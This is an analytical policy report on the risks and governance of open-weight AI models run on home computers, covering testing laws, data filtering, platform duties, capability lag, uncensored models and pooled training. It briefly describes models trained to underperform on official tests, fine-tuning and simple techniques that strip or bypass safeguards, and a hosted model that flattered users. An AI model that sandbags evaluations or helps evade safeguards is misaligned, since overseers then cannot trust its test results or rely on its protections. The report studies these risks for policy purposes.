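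A developer can also release a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let selected security organisations test the model, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights last. Z.AI employees helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own work. The framework also recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't monitor or cut off users after publishing the weights.

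In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing standards they propose, and most met none.

Comparing each model only with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, did about as well, so by that comparison gpt-oss added little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models were each 5% more dangerous than the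 last, every one might pass, yet the total increase would be 63%. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and want developers to review the cumulative trend.

Governments could make model testing compulsory. The EU has required it for the most advanced models since August 2025 (RAND, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require tests before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A draft Senate bill would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* propose release conditions that depend on a model's risk, so that ordinary models would face few restrictions.

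A testing law still has to specify which models need tests, since nobody can examine every fine-tuned model hobbyists upload. Ansari therefore sees compute thresholds as a useful first filter but not a complete system. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones could fall below the thresholds and go untested. Puri points out that a dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests.

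National laws have limited reach as well. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American testing law might keep them off American websites, but the weights would still be available elsewhere. Hedlin recommends that the United States develop safer open-weight models of its own. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with freedom of speech in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections regardless.

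### Removing dangerous knowledge and resisting tampering

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it. They usually train the finished model to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" a subject. This tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update on safeguards, cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse such protections.

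Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders tested them. If each step uses 16 examples of 500 tokens, 300 steps come to 2.4 million tokens. At the speed of the fine-tuning job described earlier, one gaming card would need only about an hour to process them with a 32-billion-parameter model.

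Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats before training, so their models never learned it. Casper and colleagues report that models trained this way can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

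Even thousands of training steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars in computing. The harder part might be finding the missing material to train on, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answers. Someone at home can do the same by giving the model a textbook or connecting it to a search engine.

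How well filtering works also depends on the subject and the method. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found filtering gpt-oss's training data ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers can leave out a whole area of science. It is harder with hacking, because defending computers takes much the same knowledge as attacking them. It would do almost nothing against the phishing or disinformation campaigns Puri describes, since a model that can write an ordinary work email can also write a fraudulent one.

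Filtering helps against a few specialised dangers, and the burden falls on developers. Home users would notice little unless they wanted a model for legitimate work in one of the filtered-out subjects.

### Duties on model-sharing sites

Most people who run models at home get them from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. A law could require these sites to remove models built for abuse, check the identity of people who download the most capable models, or keep records for investigators. Tse and colleagues regard these sites, along with companies that run models for customers, as the main points of control left after a model is released. Ansari similarly finds that fine-tuning removes a model's built-in controls but can leave a platform's controls in place. Those platform controls no longer apply once someone has downloaded the model and runs it at home.

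Britain has already legislated on models for making child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects a site that unknowingly stores such a model for a user, provided that it removes the model promptly once it knows. Sites therefore don't have to inspect every upload in advance, but they can't ignore a report that they are storing one of these models.

Casper and colleagues write that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to identify models that break their rules. They host an enormous number of models, and a model's name or description may reveal nothing about what it can do. Testing each one properly would take a lot of computing power, especially if the tests included fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that the original developer's usage restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

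A broad duty would also affect lawful hobbyists. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight models have had their safeguards removed, and forum members use these "uncensored" models for horror fiction as well as for any harmful purposes. If a site had to delete every model that refuses fewer requests than the original, it would prevent much of what these hobbyists do. A rule about models built for a particular crime would affect far fewer people.

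*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes Californian proposals that assumed one company controls a product from development to use. Open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change the proposals while keeping their safety aims. More than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, have also signed a letter asking for targeted measures on open-weight models instead of sweeping restrictions.

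People can share files privately or through sites abroad, whatever the rule. Moody (2026), in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, makes the same point about European copyright law, which relies on large platforms to police their users. That approach fails when people make the material on their own computers. Duties on the main sites would still make harmful models harder for casual users to find, which matters because many people who could misuse a ready-made model wouldn't know how to make one.

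### Offences for models built for abuse

Governments can also punish the person who makes or keeps a harmful model, whatever hardware it runs on. The Crime and Policing Act criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The law covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it would apply to a fine-tuned model on a home computer even if the owner had never used the model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

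The act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but these offences were still not in force in late August. At that time, the official text marked the versions for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland as "prospective".

The wording excludes most home users. A general image model isn't covered just because it could produce illegal pictures. Somebody must have made or adapted it for that purpose. A person charged with possession has a defence if they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was, or if somebody sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the online safety regulator.

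This approach suits the problem well because people have often adapted open-weight image models to make such images, and a model adapted this way has no legitimate private use. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the act also targets AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Both sets of offences apply to individuals as well as companies.

A similar offence for fraud or disinformation would be much harder to write. A phishing gang can use the same unmodified model as a student writing job applications. Possessing that model can't sensibly be a crime, so the law has to punish the fraud itself, as it already does.

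Even the clearest offences are hard to detect. A model running offline sends nothing to a company that could report it, so police will mostly find one while investigating something else. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power that would let border officers make people unlock their devices, but only at the border and only when officers reasonably suspect them of carrying abuse images. A possession offence gives police grounds to act when they find a model, and may deter some people from keeping one, but police still won't know how many exist.

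### Defences at the target

Other measures are designed to make criminals' attacks fail, on the assumption that criminals will have capable models. Banks, employers, laboratories and public authorities are then responsible for stopping the attacks.

In the Ubiquiti fraud, criminals impersonated employees and asked colleagues to transfer money. If staff had to confirm every large transfer by calling a known number, a better-written email would help criminals much less. A bank could also delay an unusual payment, or a family could agree on a password for when a relative phones in distress. Some of these checks cost very little, and they work against human fraudsters too.

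Regulators could also try to stop biological weapons at the production stage. A model can describe a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to make it, and that may involve ordering DNA from a company. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks, in which the supplier would compare each order with known dangerous sequences and could refuse it or ask who wants it and why. The check doesn't depend on which model the customer used, but a customer who fails it may find another supplier that doesn't check.

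Puri suggests using AI to detect cloned voices or to find and repair weaknesses in software, and educating the public better about deception. Watermarks could help people recognise AI-generated material, though someone running a model at home can usually remove them. Filters for offensive language wouldn't catch much fraud, because a phone scam's script may sound like an ordinary sales call.

These defences are expensive to provide everywhere. Puri cites surveys showing that organisations struggled to deal with AI threats, often because they lacked money, expertise or an incentive. The costs also fall on potential victims, while developers and users get most of the benefits of open models. There is no good point at which to intervene in some harms. A fake nude image can hurt its victim as soon as someone shares it, and no bank or laboratory is involved that could block it. Puri also notes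 that making and distributing a vaccine could be much harder than releasing a disease.

### If released weights turn out to be dangerous

All the measures that act on a model before release share a serious weakness because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the copies people have downloaded would keep working even if OpenAI deleted its own. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

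A model can also become more capable after its release if users fine-tune it, give it new tools, or let it work on a problem for longer. Even a careful test before release may therefore miss something the model can do a year later.

Supporters of this approach answer that developers should leave a margin for such improvements and release models gradually. Anthropic, an American developer, gave a few trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding security flaws, so that they could prepare their defences. That model was hosted, but Thinking Machines proposes similar stages before publishing weights. If testers find a serious problem during these stages, the developer can still keep the weights private.

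Hardware rules don't solve the recall problem either. As Aarne and Petrie pointed out, a ban on new gaming cards would leave the old ones in use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks only if they act at the right points in the supply chain. MIRI's training limits could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but they apply mainly to data centres, so they are a weak argument for restricting home machines.

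Sytsma's RAND analysis, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), gives the best reply to the objection. Sytsma argues that a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so more people want it and controls become harder to enforce. Export controls and limits on cloud access delay its spread but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma would use that time to guard the things people need to turn the ability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

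How well this approach works depends on the harm. Models good enough for phishing are already public, so banks and employers have to adapt even if the next release is restricted. Biological weapons still require materials and laboratory work, which governments can monitor. Cyberattacks require little more than a computer and a target with an unpatched flaw, so delaying a model's release helps only if people use the time to install patches.

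If a model let one person cause a catastrophe without needing anything scarce, most of these defences would fail, and the only remedy would be not to release the model. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers should suspend the release of a model that crosses its limits for unacceptable risk, but the framework is voluntary.

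## How far home machines trail the frontier and what harm they enable

Staged releases and stronger defences help only if dangerous abilities reach home users late enough for other people to prepare. Capability lag is the time between an ability appearing in a frontier model and in one that runs at home. Published figures range from about two months to a year, mostly because they measure different things. The shortest are for the best open-weight models regardless of size, which few people can run at home.

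### Models that fit on one gaming card

The best measurement of the home lag dates from August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's older RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090, at about 4 bits each. (The figure of 50 billion given earlier sets aside less working space.)

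| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and measured the gap between the lines. Individual models show a similar gap. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% seven months later.

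Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. This is consistent with the full-year lag on LM Arena, where voters ask their own questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

The size limit is too high for long tasks, because Epoch AI assumed conversations of 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens in one answer. At that length, the cache would need about 15 GB instead of 6.6 GB, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. But the comparison left out methods, like the one Strata uses, that fit bigger models by keeping part of them in slower memory.

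Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes no newer version of this comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough update. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). This puts the Qwen model 10 to 12 months behind, but the margin of error is several points, so the true lag could easily be a few months shorter or longer. Epoch AI scored a version hosted by Alibaba, and compressing the model for a gaming card would make it slightly worse.

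Newer tests suggest a wider gap. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The best closed model scored 58. K2 Horizon MoVA 36B, which fits on a gaming card, scores 14 and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scores 6, according to the company's December article on MiniCPM5, another small model. These may not be the best models of their size, and converting the gap into months would require scores for older frontier models.

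The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one also widened from 3 points to 12 when the index was rebuilt. Developers' tuning to public tests may explain part of this, but the new index also has harder and longer tasks, and open models may be worse at those. A year is a reasonable estimate of how far a single gaming card trails the frontier, though the lag may be longer on harder and longer tasks.

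### The best open-weight models of any size

The lag is much shorter for people who can run any open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best ones were four months behind the frontier on average between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. This count is lenient because it treats an open model as caught up if the remaining difference could be due to chance. If the open model must outscore the closed one, the lag rises to six months. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

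The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

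Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on these simulations. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

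CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag in October, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry used a different index from AISI, so the two results don't show whether the gap grew over the summer.

### Why most homes can't run the largest models

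Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Holding them would take eighteen RTX 5090s, which together cost at least $90,000. Six linked desktops with 128 GB of memory each could also hold the model, for a total of about $21,000 to $47,000.

The desktops could write at most about ten tokens a second with Ergo, assuming they take turns and each reads 270 GB a second. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters, or 27.5 GB of weights, for each token. How far a home user is behind the frontier depends on their budget. Someone with one gaming card is about a year behind, while someone with six desktops could slowly run a model that is six months behind.

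Speed matters most for agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves. The small models in Artificial Analysis' December article wrote 84,000 to 99,000 tokens per task. The Corsair desktop, which runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 19.8 tokens a second, would take 71 to 83 minutes to write that many. Ergo on linked desktops would need well over two hours.

An RTX 5090 gaming card is faster and would finish in about 15 minutes at the limit of 110 tokens a second worked out earlier. Real speeds can be well below that limit, which Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes to severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the models. Long tasks also fill the card's memory. At a quarter of a megabyte per token, a cache of 90,000 tokens takes about 22 GB and won't fit on a 32 GB card beside 16 GB of weights. Some newer models have smaller caches,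 and an agent can discard old text, though it may lose important information.

A patient owner can leave the machine running overnight, so slowness mainly limits how many long tasks one person can attempt.

### What the theory predicts

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too. Large companies therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Individuals get those abilities later, when the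 companies already have newer ones.

The leaders lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps. Some harmful uses probably have ceilings too. Once a cloned voice is good enough to convince a victim's family, a better clone adds little.

Since home users run models that companies have already trained, the home lag also depends on companies' decisions to publish weights.

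Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even without a ceiling on particular tasks. They use a formula that relates training computation *C*, in FLOP, to loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

*L* = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each further increase in computation lowers the loss by less, and no amount brings it below 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, better chips and methods make a dollar about 3.9 times as effective as it was the year before. The table applies their formula and adds the time lag, which they don't calculate.

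| Years since the start | Difference in loss | Small developer's lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in loss between frontier and home models peaks after a little over three years and then almost disappears, even though the lag in months keeps growing. So the lag is a poor measure of how much better the leading model is.

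People who only run models should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective model size a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, until the user can run the best model available. They derive that rate from the falling prices of hosted models, but home hardware became more expensive in 2026. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year, which is better support because it doesn't depend on hardware prices.

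The theory assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text they generate themselves, and developers now rely heavily on both. They also make an exception for contests, where a small advantage can decide who wins, and hacking is often a contest between attacker and defender. In their evidence from real models, cheap hosted models were catching up with the best, but among models of a fixed size the gap was constant or growing.

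### Whether the lag gives society time to prepare

Hacking provides the best test so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Organisations with early access used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Z.ai released it in August, so defenders had about four months' head start.

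That was enough time to find many flaws, but somebody still had to fix each one and users had to install the fix. Publishing a fix can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied these fixes and worked out the flaws behind them. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. A head start of several months doesn't help with a flaw fixed last week, so software makers would have to deliver updates faster.

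Even if the lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability can grow. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or 1.1 a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, a gain of about 15 points in under seven months, or 2.2 a month. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as it adds results, so the comparison is rough. If the pace has doubled, defenders have a bigger advantage while the lag lasts, but they must also prepare for bigger jumps in what home users can do.

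Pilz and colleagues expect stronger models to help defenders more against some dangers than against others. A stronger model can find software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. But it might not find a cure for a biological threat that a weaker model helped design, and a lag of four months or even a year may also be too short to test and manufacture a cure.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned of AI-driven attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking models from criminals.

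For most crimes, the extra months before an AI ability reaches gaming cards add little protection. A criminal who can't run the newest open-weight model at home can run it on rented chips or use a hosted copy. This delay matters more when criminals need to keep everything on their own machines.

### Models with their safeguards removed

People who run models privately can also choose the "uncensored" versions described earlier, which are common. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counted more than 8,000 Hugging Face pages offering them. Sokhansanj tested 20, which complied with about 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models. More than half of the versions came as GGUF files, the format most home programs use. The count doesn't measure how many people use these models or what they use them for, and uploaders often post the same model several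 times at different levels of compression.

Some models refuse so little that nobody needs to alter them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, a government body, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open-weight models.

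### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that privately run models cause harm comes from recorded cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

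Home hardware probably made a difference here. Open-weight image models already ran on ordinary gaming cards in 2023, while the main hosted services prohibited such images and could report people who asked for them. Renting a chip would have meant leaving payment records and putting illegal material on someone else's computer.

A Wisconsin case from 2024 shows how police can still find an offender. Federal prosecutors accused a man of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account for sending such images to a boy, and police found more evidence on his laptop. They might never have known about the images if he had kept them to himself.

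People don't need a home machine to make fake nude images of adults and classmates, because hosted services readily make them. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that offered to "undress" people in photographs. Restricting home hardware would not have affected these sites, which had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

### Fraud and cloned voices

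Criminals have used AI for fraud, but the recorded cases rarely show what hardware they used. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Public accounts don't identify the software or the machine used to make the fakes.

The perpetrators in one well-documented case of voice cloning used a hosted service. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The person who made the recording used ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech over the internet. The calls were political deception, but a fraudster could use the same kind of service to imitate a relative.

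The claim that home machines would do just as well is a projection. In Puri's simulations, one old data-centre card could supply much of the computing for a phishing or voice-cloning campaign, but the simulations don't show that anyone has done this. If hosted services began to check carefully whose voice a customer was copying, some fraudsters would switch to models they could run themselves, and home machines would become more important.

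### Cyberattacks

The best-known recorded attacks that used AI models relied on hosted services. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model would have fitted on a gaming graphics card, but the attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its closed model Claude against about thirty organisations.

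Researchers at New York University wrote the ransomware PromptLock as a prototype, so it counts as an experiment. When the security company ESET found it in August 2025, it looked like the first ransomware to use a privately run model. It used Ollama to run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

The most alarming experiments used models too big for a gaming card, including GLM-5.2, which AISI tested, and GLM-5.3, which attacked Firefox. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

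An attacker has little financial reason to use a home machine. AISI calculated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

A home machine might also be too slow. If the Firefox attacks cost as much per token as GLM-5.2 did, $1,000 would buy about 2 billion tokens. A home machine that read and wrote a thousand tokens a second would take 25 days to process them, and the update might have reached users by then.

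The main advantage of a private model for an attacker is that no company can watch the attack or stop it. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, and Hugging Face could have cut off the malicious software. The attacker could also get much of the same secrecy by running an open-weight model on rented chips, since the company that rents them out may not monitor what its customers do.

### Biological weapons

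There appears to be no public record of a biological attack involving a privately run model. The evidence consists of experiments and projections, and most of the experiments measure what a model knows or whether it refuses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, but that doesn't show how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

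Models that fit at home are probably less useful for this, because a small model can store fewer facts. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, which rewards right answers and penalises invented ones, Qwen3.8 27B scores −6 and K2 Horizon MoVA 36B scores −11. A negative score means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones, and someone planning an attack would have trouble telling which answers were right. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a model lacking this knowledge can still use a text that contains it, so access to scientific papers might make up for part of the weakness.

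The stronger reason for concern about home machines is specialised scientific models, which can be much smaller than general chatbots. For a chatbot, home hardware adds little that a rented chip wouldn't provide. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a research tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. One gaming card could do that much computation in about nine days. They think similar tools could play an important part in developing a weapon, although knowing a protein's shape is a long way from making one. A regulator who watched only for abilities that reach home machines a year after the frontier might miss such a tool, because somebody could train it at home from the start.

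## Whether home computing can help build frontier AI

The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take one gaming card about 125,000 years. Nobody will train a frontier model alone at home, but home machines could contribute in two ways. Thousands of owners could train one model together over the internet, which is called pooled training. Someone with a few cards could also discover a better training method, which large companies would then use on their own chips.

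Either would weaken compute governance, because regulators could no longer count on finding all the important work in large data centres.

### How separate machines train one model

In a data centre, each group of chips works on its own share of the training text. After every step, all the groups combine their results and adjust the model's weights together. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla estimates how long training would take if the groups shared their results over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 235,000 steps. Sharing the results would take about eight days per step, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

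DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gets round this by sharing results much less often:

1. Every machine starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains its copy on different text for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, without contacting the others.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference contains everything that its training changed.
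4. The machines exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every machine applies the average to the starting weights. All the copies are then identical again, and the next round begins.

If *θ* stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, *θ*ᵣ for machine *r*'s weights at the end, and *R* for the number of machines, the new shared weights are:

*θ* − *α* × (sum of all the differences *θ* − *θ*ᵣ) ÷ *R*

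The number *α* sets how far to move. When it is 1, the result is the average of all the copies. The original DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the change is 20 GB. Over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, sending it takes:

20 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 100 million bits a second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

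A machine that uploaded after every training step would spend nearly all its time on uploads. If it trained for five hours between uploads, uploading would take only 8% of its time.

Compression helps even more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, for an average of 0.22 bits per parameter. The 20 GB change shrinks to about 270 MB and takes 22 seconds to upload. Each machine also keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes can build up until they are large enough to send.

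When machines train copies of a model separately, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is worse than a model trained in one place. Sevilla cites tests in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase has this effect too, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

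### Why most gaming cards can't take part

Memory is a problem as well as bandwidth, because DiLoCo requires every participant to hold and train the whole model. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 GB. That would fill five RTX 5090s and leave no working space. A single 32 GB card could train at most 2 billion parameters this way. Moving some of this data to the computer's ordinary memory raises the limit but slows training.

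Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters, which needs about 1,150 GB of memory to train. They therefore expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A complete server with eight of these chips costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Some projects keep the model small enough for ordinary home computers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* has about 657 million parameters and would need about 10.5 GB of memory during training. However, its published weights are random starting values, which volunteers are meant to train together. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes another option, *relay* training, in which a run passes from one GPU to the next because each step depends on the one before. The machines don't have to exchange data constantly, but a hundred volunteers taking turns finish no sooner than one volunteer working all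 the time.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops pooled training, instead splits the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages, each containing a few of the model's layers. Each participant's card holds only one stage. A coordinating computer sends a piece of text to a card with the first stage, passes the intermediate result to a card with the second, and so on through the last stage. It then works backwards through the same cards to find out how each should adjust its weights. Faster cards get more work, and the coordinator skips any card that stops responding.

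Two other methods keep the traffic manageable. Pluralis restricts the intermediate results to a limited set of patterns, which makes them about a hundred times smaller. Cards that hold the same stage average only a small part of their weights every 20 steps, and they keep training while they do it.

Avraham and colleagues still required a connection of 200 megabits a second, more than three times the typical home upload speed that Sevilla gives, because exchanges failed more often at 50 or 100 in their tests. So splitting the model solves most of the memory problem, but many homes would lack the required bandwidth.

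### Who supplied the chips in the public runs

The table lists the main public runs that trained a language model from scratch. The FLOP figures come from the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s in data centres |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved participants, almost certainly with data-centre servers |
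| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 participants at a time, each with eight or more B200s |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the company's own |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | home and cloud machines |

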